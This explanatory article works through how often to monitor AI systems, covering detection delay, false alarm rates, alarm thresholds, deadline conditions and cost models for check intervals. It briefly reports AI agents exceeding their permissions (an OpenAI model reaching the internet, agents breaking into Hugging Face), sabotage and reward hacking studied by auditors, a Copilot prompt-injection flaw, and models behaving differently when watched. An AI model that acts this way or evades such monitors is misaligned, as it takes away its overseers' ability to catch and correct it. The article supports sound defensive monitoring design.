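# How often to monitor AI risks: detection speed, false alarms and the design of feedback loops

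## What a monitoring loop does and how its speed and errors are measured

In AI safety, monitoring means repeatedly observing an AI system while people train or use it, to find harmful behaviour early enough to act on it. Developers also test their models before release, but a test covers only what the testers thought of. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) identifies emergent behaviour, adversarial attacks and unforeseen uses as sources of failures that appear only after release.

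Anyone monitoring AI risks must decide how often to look, how much to look at, when to raise an alarm and what the alarm sets off. The answers vary widely with the risk. An AI agent (a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line) can delete a database in minutes, while a model's skill at finding software flaws may grow over months. Statisticians call the general problem change detection, and people working in manufacturing, medicine and network security dealt with it long before language models existed.

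### The steps of the loop

A monitoring loop is the repeated cycle of observing a system, scoring what one sees, deciding whether to raise an alarm, responding, and correcting the system or the monitor. Take a company that runs a million AI agent sessions a day, each session being one task from start to finish: fixing a bug, say, or reconciling a batch of invoices. Suppose that ten of the million go badly wrong, because the agent helps itself to credentials that nobody gave it or because a user steers it into attacking someone's server. The company does not know which ten. (The figures are invented, and round, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

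The company first observes the agent, using software to record the user's request, the commands the agent ran, their results and, where the model provides one, the chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before it acts or answers). Later steps cannot use anything missing from this record.

The monitor, which is a person, program or model, then scores the observations for signs of a risk. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the AI developer Anthropic runs on its Claude models, in which the model that held the conversation is also the monitor. After each response, the system appends a short instruction, and Claude returns a compact assessment of whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused, along with a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

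To decide, the monitor compares the score with an alarm threshold, the score or level of evidence at which it raises an alarm. The threshold can be a set of conditions instead of a single number. For example, *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) counts a trace (the record of an agent's actions) as detected if a language model judges at least one action in it malicious or at least three suspicious.

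The response to an alarm begins with triage, which sorts real cases from false ones and sets their urgency. A person or program then stops the session, revokes the credentials or closes the account. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the overseer needs both the understanding to see that action is needed and the control to take it. Some monitors have no power to act, such as Anthropic's self-assessment, which flags conversations for later investigation and leaves the blocking to separate real-time safeguards, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*.

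Last, the company corrects the system or the monitor. It may remove a permission that the agent misused, add the missed case to the monitor's tests, or move the monitor's threshold. If it skips this step, the same failures and false alarms will recur in tomorrow's million sessions.

### Where the time goes

The time from the start of a problem to its containment has two main parts, detection delay and response time. Detection delay runs from the start of the problem to the alarm it causes, and consists of waiting for the next check and then gathering enough evidence to cross the alarm threshold. Response time runs from the alarm to an action that stops or limits the harm, and consists of triage and the action itself.

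Suppose the company checks its logs once an hour. If a problem starts at a random moment, the next check comes 30 minutes later on average. The monitor then takes 20 minutes to gather enough of the record to raise an alarm, the alarm spends four hours in the triage queue, and an engineer takes ten minutes to cut off the agent's access. The table compares this setup with two changes the company might pay for, made separately and together.

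| Minutes, on average | Hourly looks | Looks every minute | Hourly looks, faster triage | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next look | 30 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.5 |
| Gathering evidence | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Triage | 240 | 240 | 15 | 15 |
| Action | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 300 | 270.5 | 75 | 45.5 |

Checking sixty times as often cuts the total time by less than a tenth, because most of that time is spent in the queue. Reducing triage to 15 minutes cuts it by three quarters. After that, more frequent checks become worth considering, since they remove about 40% of the remaining time. Even these figures probably overstate the benefit of frequent checks, because the table treats the four parts as independent. In practice, each additional check is another chance of a false alarm, and false alarms lengthen the queue.

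Published figures often cover only some parts of the loop. When a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet in September 2026, the company's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Those 18 minutes don't include triage or any later step.

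For rare failures, gathering evidence can take up most of the detection time. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that such failures "may require prolonged observation to detect". If an agent misbehaves in a certain way once in ten million sessions, the company in the example will wait ten days on average for a single instance and may need several to recognise a pattern, so checking every minute instead of every hour makes little difference.

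### Counting the errors

Suppose now that the company's monitor scores every session and that a day's results come out like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless sessions | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |

The base rate is the share of all cases examined that are real problems, here 10 in a million, or 0.001%. The detection rate (also called sensitivity, recall or the true positive rate) is the share of real problems that raise an alarm, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 1,000 out of 999,990, or 0.1%.

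With about a million harmless sessions a day, a false positive rate of 0.1% produces a false alarm frequency (the number of false alarms per day, month or year) of 1,000 a day, or one every 86 seconds. If each takes ten minutes to check, the company needs about 167 hours of checking a day. If traffic doubles, the frequency doubles too, even though the rate stays the same. People can also easily misread the rate as the share of alarms that are false. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is below 1% here, because only 8 of the 1,008 alarms point to a harmful session.

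Real monitors can have false positive rates well above 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment on the model Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a million harmless sessions a day would produce 10,000 false alarms, which partly explains why the assessment includes a priority for human review. The 78% is a share of what another monitor flags, so it leaves out harmful conversations that both monitors miss. Evaluators often have to rely on this kind of substitute because nobody has a complete list of the real cases.

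The meaning of a published error rate depends on its unit. If a monitor judges single actions with a false positive rate of 0.1% per action, and a session contains 100 actions, the chance that a harmless session gets at least one flag is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, provided the errors are independent. A company with one million harmless sessions a day would then have about 95,000 of them flagged, compared with 1,000 if the 0.1% rate applied to whole sessions.

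A false alarm rate also depends on which harmless cases are counted. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) studies monitors for reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit by exploiting the way its work is scored instead of doing the task. It reports false alarms separately for agents that honestly succeeded and agents that honestly failed, which is sensible because an honest failure can look a lot like an attempt to cheat. Its primary criterion allows false alarms on up to 20% of the honest failures. If a tenth of the company's million sessions were honest failures, a monitor that only just met this criterion would flag 20,000 of those failures a day.

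These rates describe only the activity the monitor examines. Coverage is the share of the activity needing monitoring that the monitor examines. If the company scores a random fifth of its sessions with the same monitor, it catches 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of the harmful ones, or 1.6 a day instead of 8. False alarms also fall to 200 a day, so the system may look better to the staff who triage alerts. Gaps in coverage are seldom random. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, the episode began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where the company had no monitors for misaligned behaviour running, so the detection rate of its monitors elsewhere made no difference.

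### Three things called frequency

The question "How often do you monitor?" can be about the sampling interval, which is the time between two successive looks at the same system or measure. It can also be about coverage, since a company that examines one session in five may well say that it checks "every fifth session". Or it can be about how often the company revises the monitor's instructions, threshold or training examples.

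Improving one of these does little for the others. If the company checks a fifth of its sessions every hour and revises the monitor every three months, switching to checks every minute still leaves four fifths of the harmful sessions unexamined. If it then checks every session, it will still miss a new kind of attack that the monitor cannot recognise until the next revision, up to three months away. Descriptions of real systems also mix these quantities. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* mentions checks at the end of each turn of an agent's work, which is an interval, and a random 5% of the activity that passes an initial screening, which is coverage.

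### Who runs the loop, and what they can see

The developer trains the model and has the deepest view of it. It can read the model's internal activity as well as its text, and it can watch training runs that no outsider knows about. The deployer, which uses the model in a product or business, usually sees none of the internal activity but knows the context, such as whether an employee was entitled to a file or a customer was owed a refund. The company in the example is a deployer if it rents its model, and both developer and deployer if it trained the model itself.

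Privacy arrangements can further divide what each party sees. Under zero data retention, the developer keeps no copy of a customer's conversations, and older safeguards for such customers screened each request separately. An attacker can evade this screening by spreading the work over several requests that each look harmless. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes one attempted remedy, in which the conversations stay in storage that the customer controls and automated systems search them for patterns across requests. The customer's own security team receives the resulting cases, and Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations. Scoring and triage therefore happen in different organisations, and any delay in the handover counts towards the response time.

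Regulators see less of any one system but more of the whole field. They rely largely on company reports, public disclosures and news coverage, all of which arrive after the event. An outside evaluator typically gets access to a model or a set of transcripts for a limited time, so it can examine a small part of the system closely. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from slower oversight, which uses aggregate data over days or weeks. Unfair treatment of one group of applicants, for example, may show up only in the aggregate data.

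Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor sees every indicator of harm. Their best quantitative evidence is a 2025 analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which Yan and colleagues found that people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents. A monitoring loop with no channel for complaints from users and staff would presumably have detected many of those incidents later or not at all.

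### Speed against false alarms

For a given data stream and method, a lower alarm threshold speeds up detection but causes more false alarms, whoever runs the loop.

A simpler monitor shows why. It watches continuously and counts odd actions, such as opening a file the task does not need. In this example, harmless sessions last an hour and average 0.1 odd actions, while a hijacked session produces three an hour until someone stops it. If odd actions occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, so we can calculate the effects of each threshold exactly.

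| Alarm at the | Average time to alarm in a hijacked session | Harmless sessions flagged | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| first odd action | 20 minutes | 9.5% | about 95,000 |
| second | 40 minutes | 0.47% | about 4,700 |
| third | 60 minutes | 0.015% | about 155 |

Raising the alarm at the second odd action instead of the third detects a hijacked agent 20 minutes sooner but produces 30 times as many false alarms. Raising it at the first odd action gains another 20 minutes and multiplies the false alarms by another 20. The right threshold depends on what a hijacked agent can do in 20 minutes and on how many alarms the company can check.

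*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) found a much worse version of the same tradeoff when auditors had 90 minutes to judge whether a piece of AI research contained sabotage. Flagging every case that the auditors rated at least 54% likely to contain sabotage caught 51% of the sabotage and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest work. Lowering the threshold to 30% raised those figures to 82% and 73%, so a flag was only weak evidence of sabotage. More time may have helped the auditors. The chance that they rated a random sabotaged case above a random honest one rose from 0.51 after 30 minutes to 0.59 after 90, where 0.5 is guessing, but the uncertainty around that change easily includes no improvement.

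The trade-off between speed and false alarms is fixed only while the data and the method stay the same. If the company in the example started recording which files each task requires, its monitor could tell odd actions from ordinary ones more reliably. Say harmless sessions then showed 0.05 odd actions on average and hijacked ones showed six an hour. An alarm at the second odd action would come after 20 minutes, with about 1,200 false alarms a day, compared with 95,000 at the same speed using the old data.

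*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* tests a gate, a set of rules that picks out which actions a language model should audit. Tuning the gate and the audit instructions together raised the detection rate from 37.0% to 72.8% and lowered the false positive rate from 13.2% to 5.9%. Auditing without a gate had a higher detection rate, 81.5%, but it wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe traces and used more than three times as many tokens (the units of text a language model processes) as the tuned version. These results come from one collection of test tasks, and a gate tuned on one kind of traffic may well do worse on another.

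The system being monitored can also provide better data. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor, at any threshold, than one that leaves it out. A change in the model's training can therefore make a monitor slower or less accurate even if the monitor stays the same.

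## Working out how quickly each kind of risk must be caught

A designer needs a deadline for each kind of risk before choosing a sampling interval or an alarm threshold.

### The deadline condition

A monitoring loop can prevent serious harm only if

*sampling interval + analysis time + response time < time from the first visible sign to serious or irreversible harm.*

Analysis time is how long the monitor takes to gather and score enough evidence for an alarm. The time on the right is the window for action. The whole sampling interval counts because a problem may start just after a sample is taken, although the average wait is only half the interval. Subtracting the analysis and response times from the window gives the longest interval that works. If those two times take up the whole window, no interval is short enough.

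Car makers work with a similar condition. Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics, the "fault tolerant time interval" is the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event. Texas Instruments advises customers who build its microcontrollers into vehicles to run checks often enough for the chip to detect a fault and reach a safe state within that interval. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that the standard offers very little guidance on dividing the time between detecting and reacting, so the designer largely decides.

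Suppose the company with a million agent sessions a day lets one agent issue refunds, and a mistake in its instructions makes it overpay by $2,000 an hour. The company considers a $50,000 loss serious, so the window is 25 hours. If it checks hourly, takes four hours for triage and needs half an hour for everything else, the loop takes at most 5.5 hours and the company loses up to $11,000. The loop would still fit within the window if the company checked only every 20 hours.

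But the four hours of triage are an average. If nobody works on the queue between 6 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday, an alarm raised on Friday evening can wait 63 hours. The loop then takes up to 64.5 hours and the loss can reach $129,000, so the same loop fails. It's safer to use the slow cases on the left of the condition and the fast ones on the right.

The right-hand side is also harder to measure. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) reports that car makers can record exactly when a fault occurred but rely on subjective judgement to decide when it becomes hazardous. The company's $50,000 threshold is a similar judgement. If managers had called $10,000 serious, the window would be five hours and the loop would fail on weekdays too.

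Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee an alarm, because the monitor can miss the problem. Suppose each check has an 80% chance of catching the overpayments. If the checks are independent, the company needs three of them to reach a 99% chance (1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%). Three intervals then have to fit into the window, which cuts the longest workable interval from 20.5 hours to under seven. But checks are rarely independent. A monitor that misses an overpayment at noon will probably miss it at one o'clock too, so extra checks add very little.

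### When no monitoring is fast enough

Now suppose an agent has permission to delete the customer database, and the first visible sign that it will do so is a line in its chain of thought 30 seconds before the data are gone. The company replaces its hourly checks and human triage with an automated monitor that checks every five seconds, takes ten seconds to judge what it finds and needs 20 seconds to cut off the agent's access. The whole process can take 35 seconds. Even continuous monitoring would take 30 seconds, which is all the time available, so checking more often would not fix this design.

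The company has to block the command until a monitor has checked it, so that the deletion can't finish first. The check has to come before the action becomes irreversible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that if this happens when a team deploys a piece of software, a checkpoint after deployment "can only document the result". It also warns against letting an agent continue while a reviewer considers its case, because the rejection may arrive after later steps have built on the disputed one. But if everything stops, one ambiguous case can hold up unrelated, low-risk work, so the designer has to specify whether to pause the single action, the agent's whole task, the code repository or every agent the company runs.

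Blocking also slows down harmless work, because every check takes time and every false alarm causes an interruption. If a check takes ten seconds and a session contains 100 actions, checking them all adds almost 17 minutes to the session. If only two of those actions are impossible to undo, checking just those two adds 20 seconds. A million such sessions a day would require two million checks, and a false positive rate of 0.1% per action would hold up 2,000 harmless actions. If a person needed ten minutes to release each one, releasing them all would take about 333 hours of work a day.

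Sometimes the company can lengthen the window instead. If deleted data stay recoverable for seven days, the window grows from 30 seconds to 168 hours, and even the loop with the unstaffed weekend is fast enough. Delaying large payments or limiting how many records an agent can export per hour also gives the company more time. Leaks are harder to handle this way, because closing the access prevents further copying but does not recover data already copied. According to *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026), an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

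Srikumar and Nguyen disagree with people who would restrict agents, for instance by confining them to a sandbox (an isolated environment), instead of monitoring them as they act. They argue that restrictions work only for failures that somebody predicted, which is partly true. A rule that holds every deletion covers failures whose causes nobody foresaw. But it doesn't stop harmful actions that nobody thought to list, and a company can find those only by monitoring.

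### Questions that sort the risks

How quickly a risk must be caught depends mostly on how fast the harm builds and whether anyone can undo it. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (September 2025) sorts agents by the stakes of their actions, whether those actions can be reversed, and the agents' "affordances", meaning what their design allows them to do. Stakes are high when an agent can access sensitive financial data or alter critical code, and low for tasks such as scheduling and summarising. Payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible, while work in a test environment counts as reversible. Agents have greater affordances when they pick and combine their own tools, plan at length or keep a memory between sessions, and their failures then tend to be subtler or to cascade through later steps. Agents with high stakes, irreversible actions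 and greater affordances have a stronger need for automated monitoring that can stop them partway through a task.

The three factors help a designer choose which agents to watch closely, but the designer still has to turn them into a time limit for detection, in minutes or days. That limit depends partly on how long before the harm the first signs appear. A user who plans an attack may ask about the target's software for a week beforehand, which gives the monitor a week to detect the plan. If the first visible sign is the harm itself, monitoring can only stop the harm from continuing or happening again.

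How common a problem is doesn't change how quickly it must be caught, but it affects how many false alarms there are for each real alarm and whether the designer has past cases from which to measure the time available.

Past cases are a poor guide to how quickly a risk must be caught when the source of the harm can adapt. A faulty instruction has the same effect whether or not anyone is watching, but an attacker can rehearse on another company's model first, which leaves less time to catch the attack. Models may adapt too. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, lists detecting deceptive behaviour among the barriers to monitoring, since some systems seem to act differently when monitored.

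The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, assumes that a state has already built the facilities, tested the processes and assembled the non-nuclear parts of a bomb. The state then only has to convert the diverted material, so detection should take roughly as long as conversion, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. A document on the US nuclear regulator's website lists the IAEA's detection goals as one month for unirradiated material that a state could use directly in a weapon, three months if that material is irradiated, and a year for material that needs further processing. The agency uses these goals to decide how often to inspect, and may accept longer times in a state where it has concluded that no undeclared material exists.

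The last question is whether the harm shows in a single case. If an attacker spreads 1,000 suspicious requests evenly over 200 accounts, each account makes only five, so an alarm set to go off at ten requests from one account never does. Finding the attack requires looking at requests across accounts.

With slow harm to a population, the evidence itself takes time to accumulate. Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants in general but 7% of those from one minority group. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional 5% significance test, the company needs about 2,200 qualified applicants from each group:

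*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) / 0.02² ≈ 2,200

If 100 qualified members of the minority apply each week, that takes 22 weeks. Checking the data daily would not speed it up. A company that wants to find out within three months must pool data from several employers or send the tool matched test applications before anyone uses it. Testing in advance is like blocking a command until something has checked it.

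### Six kinds of risk

The table applies these questions to six kinds of risk. Entries without a cited source are reasoned estimates, which a designer should replace with figures from their own system.

| Risk | Time from first sign to serious harm | Best signal | Reasonable cadence | Tolerable false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's unauthorised action | Seconds to minutes | The proposed action, compared with the agent's task and permissions | Before irreversible actions, during execution and across steps, in line with Partnership on AI | 1 in 10,000 harmless actions if a person must release each one; 1 in 100 if a second automated check can |
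| Misuse by one user | Minutes to days | The conversation, together with the account's history | After every response, as in the system that Zhang and colleagues describe | 1 in 1,000 conversations for human review; far fewer for closing accounts |
| A campaign spread over many accounts | Days to weeks | Links between accounts, such as payment details or tasks that fit together | Daily, over several weeks of records | A few a week, since each takes an analyst hours |
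| Drift in a deployed model's behaviour | Days to months | Error rates on a fixed set of tests and on sampled traffic | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents or system changes, as in the air traffic example of Gaube and colleagues | About one a year for each measure |
| Growth of a dangerous capability | Months, with jumps when a new model appears | Tests that give the model good tools and enough time | Before each release and every one to three months in between | Several for each real one, since an alarm leads first to more testing |
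| Slow harm across a population | Months to years | Outcomes compared between groups, and complaints | Quarterly, as in the insulin example of Gaube and colleagues, with complaints accepted at any time | About one a year across all measures |

The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. Holding an action until a person approves it takes ten minutes of work and annoys a customer. At two million irreversible actions a day, even a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 means 200 interruptions and 33 hours of checking each day. Rerunning a capability test takes some computing time and a few days of work, which is a small burden compared with unknowingly releasing a dangerous model.

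A risk that grows slowly may still need frequent monitoring. Suppose a developer expects 26 weeks to pass between its models reaching a warning level on tests of hacking skill and being able to do serious damage. The tests take three weeks and the new safeguards take 17 weeks to build, which leaves at most six weeks between tests. If the developer tests every 13 weeks, it could finish its safeguards seven weeks too late. Instead of testing more often, it could lower the warning level, which would give it more time but produce more false alarms.

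Several entries are ranges because the same label covers risks that develop at different speeds. One user may spend days preparing a fraud, while another needs only a single answer about a poison. In the second case, the developer can meet the deadline condition only by blocking, which means checking the answer before the user sees it, even if other reviews follow.

### What the guidance offers on timing

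Published guidance consistently recommends closer monitoring for riskier systems but seldom gives a number. The most detailed advice comes from Sidhu and colleagues, who recommend choosing between real-time, periodic and event-triggered monitoring according to the risk and the system's architecture. Systems in higher risk tiers should receive more frequent, detailed and comprehensive monitoring. The organisation should document the requirements for each tier and revise them after a model update, a change in how people use the system or a new sign of risk. It should also document how many false alarms and misses it will tolerate, and count both.

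Sidhu and colleagues recommend setting a target for the mean time to detection, in proportion to the risk, and a rule for what happens if the organisation misses it, such as an external audit. They accept that harms without a clear starting point will take longer to detect.

A target of this kind at least commits the organisation to a number, but a mean can hide the failures that matter. Suppose a company detects nine incidents in ten minutes each and a tenth after 20 hours. The mean is 2 hours and 9 minutes, which meets a three-hour target. But if the window was four hours, the tenth incident did its full damage. The mean also leaves out response time and incidents that nobody detects. A better target would be the share of incidents that the company contains within their window, with incidents discovered later added to the count.

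Gaube and colleagues show that a single system usually needs several deadlines. Their framework includes real-time oversight, slower oversight and a compliance layer, and monitoring in each can be continuous, scheduled or triggered by an event. In their example of automated insulin delivery, the patient checks glucose trends several times an hour, because a wrong dose can lead to unconsciousness. Clinicians and engineers review the accumulated data for recurring errors every quarter, and also review it whenever someone reports a safety incident. In air traffic control, controllers watch the AI's predictions continuously, while software maintainers review trends weekly or monthly.

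Event-triggered reviews make up for long intervals between scheduled ones. If a company reviews its model's behaviour monthly and installs an update the day after a review, a fault in the update can go unnoticed for almost a month. A review within a day of each update avoids that delay with little extra work, and the company can then focus its monthly reviews on unscheduled changes, such as a new kind of user.

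None of this guidance is based on a comparison of monitoring frequencies. Gaube and colleagues filled in their examples to try out a template, and no experiment has shown whether weekly reviews prevent more air traffic accidents than monthly ones. After workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers, NIST still listed as open questions how often to monitor, which factors should determine the frequency, and whether monitoring should depend on risk level at all. A designer who calculates a window therefore has a better basis for a schedule than one who copies a weekly or quarterly schedule from another field, provided the estimate of the window is reasonable.

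### Monitoring by risk or monitoring everything

The argument for risk tiers is mainly about cost. Srikumar and Nguyen take the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. Storing and processing a record of every reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents would be impractically expensive, and an expert in the field would have to review what the monitor flagged. They want companies to monitor an agent that checks loan applications much more heavily than one that summarises meeting notes. They argue that companies currently decide what to monitor based on their engineering budgets. Srikumar also co-wrote the Partnership on AI report, so the two works are not independent support for tiering.

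People already do something similar on their own. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), software developers who gave small, simple tasks to coding agents found that they could glance at the work in progress, or not watch it and review only the final output. Reviewing only the output is sensible if the agent edits a copy of the code that the developer can discard, but it would be a poor habit if the agent can send emails, because the review would come after they had gone out.

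The argument for watching everything is that nobody knows beforehand which sessions will go wrong. The better the tiers predict harm, the weaker this argument is. The monitor in the earlier example catches 80% of the company's ten harmful sessions a day, with 1,000 false alarms. Suppose the company now puts 5% of its sessions in a high-risk tier and lowers the alarm threshold there, which raises the detection rate to 95% and the false positive rate to 1%. In the low-risk tier it raises the threshold, so the monitor catches 60% of harmful sessions with a false positive rate of 0.02%. False alarms fall to about 690 a day, but the number of harmful sessions caught depends on which tier they are in.

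| Harmful sessions in the high-risk tier | Caught per day with tiers | Caught per day without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 9.2 | 8 |
| 7 of 10 | 8.5 | 8 |
| 5 of 10 | 7.8 | 8 |
| 1 of 10 | 6.4 | 8 |

With these figures, tiering catches more harmful sessions only if at least six of the ten fall in the high-risk tier. The company may prefer tiering even when it catches fewer, because the high-risk sessions it catches are likely to have the shortest deadlines and the worst consequences.

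It also works only while the high-risk tier is small. If half of all sessions were in that tier, the same thresholds would produce about 5,100 false alarms a day. The share of high-risk sessions does seem to be growing. Srikumar and Nguyen report that, between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for acting directly, such as editing files, running code or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use.

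Sorting agents by their purpose is risky because even an agent with a harmless purpose, such as summarising meeting notes, may let an attacker steal a user's files if it can also read them and send messages. Srikumar and Nguyen themselves mention a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract a user's sensitive files by emailing instructions to the agent, without the user clicking on anything. Sorting agents by what they can reach and change would have put that assistant near the top tier. Attackers can also choose the lowest tier once they know that fewer people monitor it.

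A company can avoid much of this dilemma by running a check that uses little computing power on everything, and a more demanding one on whatever the first check flags. Anthropic did this with its "constitutional classifiers", which look for policy violations in a model's output. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the extra computing required fell from 23% to about 1%. The company still checks all the traffic, and a session's priority for closer analysis depends on what happens in it as well as on its preassigned tier.

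The cheap first check then limits the whole system, because the sessions it lets through never reach the expensive second one. If the first catches 90% of harmful sessions and the second catches 90% of those, the company detects 81%, however good its analysts are. The company also won't know how many it misses unless somebody reviews a sample of unflagged sessions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends doing this, with particular attention to the kinds of case where the monitor is likely to fail.

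## Choosing how often to look

The deadline condition gives the longest sampling interval that still leaves time to prevent serious harm. A shorter interval may be worth the expense, because many problems do some damage every hour they continue. A simple cost model shows how short to make the interval.

### The cost of checking and the cost of waiting

Suppose each check costs *c*, problems start at random at a rate of *r* per day, and each problem does harm worth *h* per day until a check finds it. If the company checks every *T* days, it spends *c*/*T* per day on checks. A problem runs for *T*/2 days on average before the next check, so the harm comes to *r* × *h* × *T*/2 per day:

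*cost per day* = *c*/*T* + *r* × *h* × *T*/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative, −*c*/*T*² + *r* × *h*/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

*T* = √(2*c* / (*r* × *h*))

Suppose each review of how the company's agents have used their credentials takes $500 of an engineer's time. Problems start four times a year, and each costs $1 million a day. Then *r* is 4/365, and the formula gives an interval of 0.30 days, or about 7 hours.

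False alarms make each check more expensive. If a check has a 1% chance of causing one, and the company loses $50,000 each time it takes its agents offline to investigate, the average check costs $1,000 instead of $500. The best interval grows by a factor of √2, to about 10 hours.

| Interval | Checks, per day | Harm, per day | Total | Total with false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $12,000 | $230 | $12,230 | $24,230 |
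| 7 hours | $1,710 | $1,600 | $3,310 | $5,030 |
| 10 hours | $1,200 | $2,280 | $3,480 | $4,680 |
| 1 day | $500 | $5,480 | $5,980 | $6,480 |
| 1 week | $70 | $38,360 | $38,430 | $38,500 |

The total cost changes slowly near the best interval. Checking twice or half as often as the formula recommends raises it by only 25%, so the choice between seven and eight hours matters little.

When a program does the checking, false alarms can cost far more than the checks. At five cents a check and with no false alarms, the best interval in this example would be about four minutes. If one check in a thousand causes the same $50,000 false alarm, that adds $50 to the average cost of a check, and the best interval becomes 2.3 hours. A cheaper program would barely change this interval, but halving the false alarm rate would shorten it to 1.6 hours.

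### More looks, more false alarms

Suppose a monitor has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time it checks a measure. Checking daily would produce about 0.37 false alarms a year, or roughly one every three years. Checking hourly would produce about nine a year, and checking every minute about 526. Testing more measures increases the total proportionally, so a dashboard that tests 20 measures every hour would produce about 175 a year.

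If the company looks hourly instead of daily and still wants only one false alarm in three years, it has to cut the chance of a false alarm at each look to about 0.004%. With the same data and method, it has to raise the alarm threshold to do this, which delays detection and offsets some of the time gained by looking sooner.

These figures are based on the assumption that each look is an independent test. If the monitor scores the past week's data every hour, successive looks share almost all their data, so a false alarm at noon will probably persist at one o'clock. The company would then have fewer than nine separate false-alarm episodes a year, though still more than with daily looks. Vaccine safety systems repeatedly test the same growing data and use statistical corrections to account for the overlap.

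### Where the formula fails

Nobody knows *r* for a new system. But the interval depends on the square root of *r*, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by a factor of two, which costs the company 25% more than necessary. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, the company pays about five times as much as it needs to. A year without problems doesn't justify setting *r* to zero, which would mean never checking. If problems averaged three a year, there would still be a 5% chance of a year with none, so three is a reasonable cautious estimate. In the example, it gives an interval of about 8 hours.

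The formula also assumes that every check finds every problem. If each check has an independent 80% chance of finding a given problem, the average delay rises from half an interval to three quarters of one, and the best interval falls from 7 hours to 6. If the monitor instead always detects four fifths of problems and never detects the rest, the best interval rises from 7 hours to 8, because checks reduce the harm from only four fifths of the problems. In that case, the company should spend its money on a better monitor.

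When harm compounds, the best interval between checks is shorter, and long intervals are much more dangerous. Suppose the harm starts at a rate of $1 million a day, as before, but the rate doubles every three hours as a compromised agent gains access to more systems. The best interval falls only to 5 hours. But with daily checks, the average problem does $8.1 million of damage before anyone finds it, compared with $500,000 when the harm was steady. A designer who suspects that harm compounds should therefore err toward checking too often.

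Some harm comes all at once. Suppose an intruder needs two hours to copy a database, and a complete copy costs the company $1 million no matter when it finds out. If a check stops the copying immediately, checks every two hours prevent every theft and cost $6,000 a day. That is less than the roughly $11,000 a day the company would otherwise lose on average with four attempts a year. If the intruder needs only one hour, the company has to check hourly to prevent every theft, which costs $12,000 a day, more than the thefts would. Checking less often doesn't help, because each check still costs $500 and prevents only about $460 of losses on average. The company should look for a cheaper check, or slow down or block large exports.

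### Testing equipment that sits idle

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem with emergency equipment, such as standby diesel generators. A fault in an idle generator stays hidden until someone tests the generator or needs it.

In *Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing*, Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely (1981) look for the interval that minimises average unavailability, the share of time when the equipment could not respond. If a component fails at a constant rate of λ per hour and the plant tests it every *T* hours, the chance of a failure between two tests is about λ*T*, provided that λ*T* is small. A failure goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, so the component is unavailable for about λ*T*/2 of the time.

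A test that takes τ hours, during which the component cannot respond, adds another τ/*T*. The sum has the same form as the cost model, with lost hours in place of dollars, so the best interval is √(2τ/λ). For a component that fails once in 10,000 hours and takes 10 hours to test, that is 447 hours, or about 19 days, which leaves the component unavailable about 4.5% of the time. Any interval between 287 and 697 hours keeps unavailability within 10% of the minimum.

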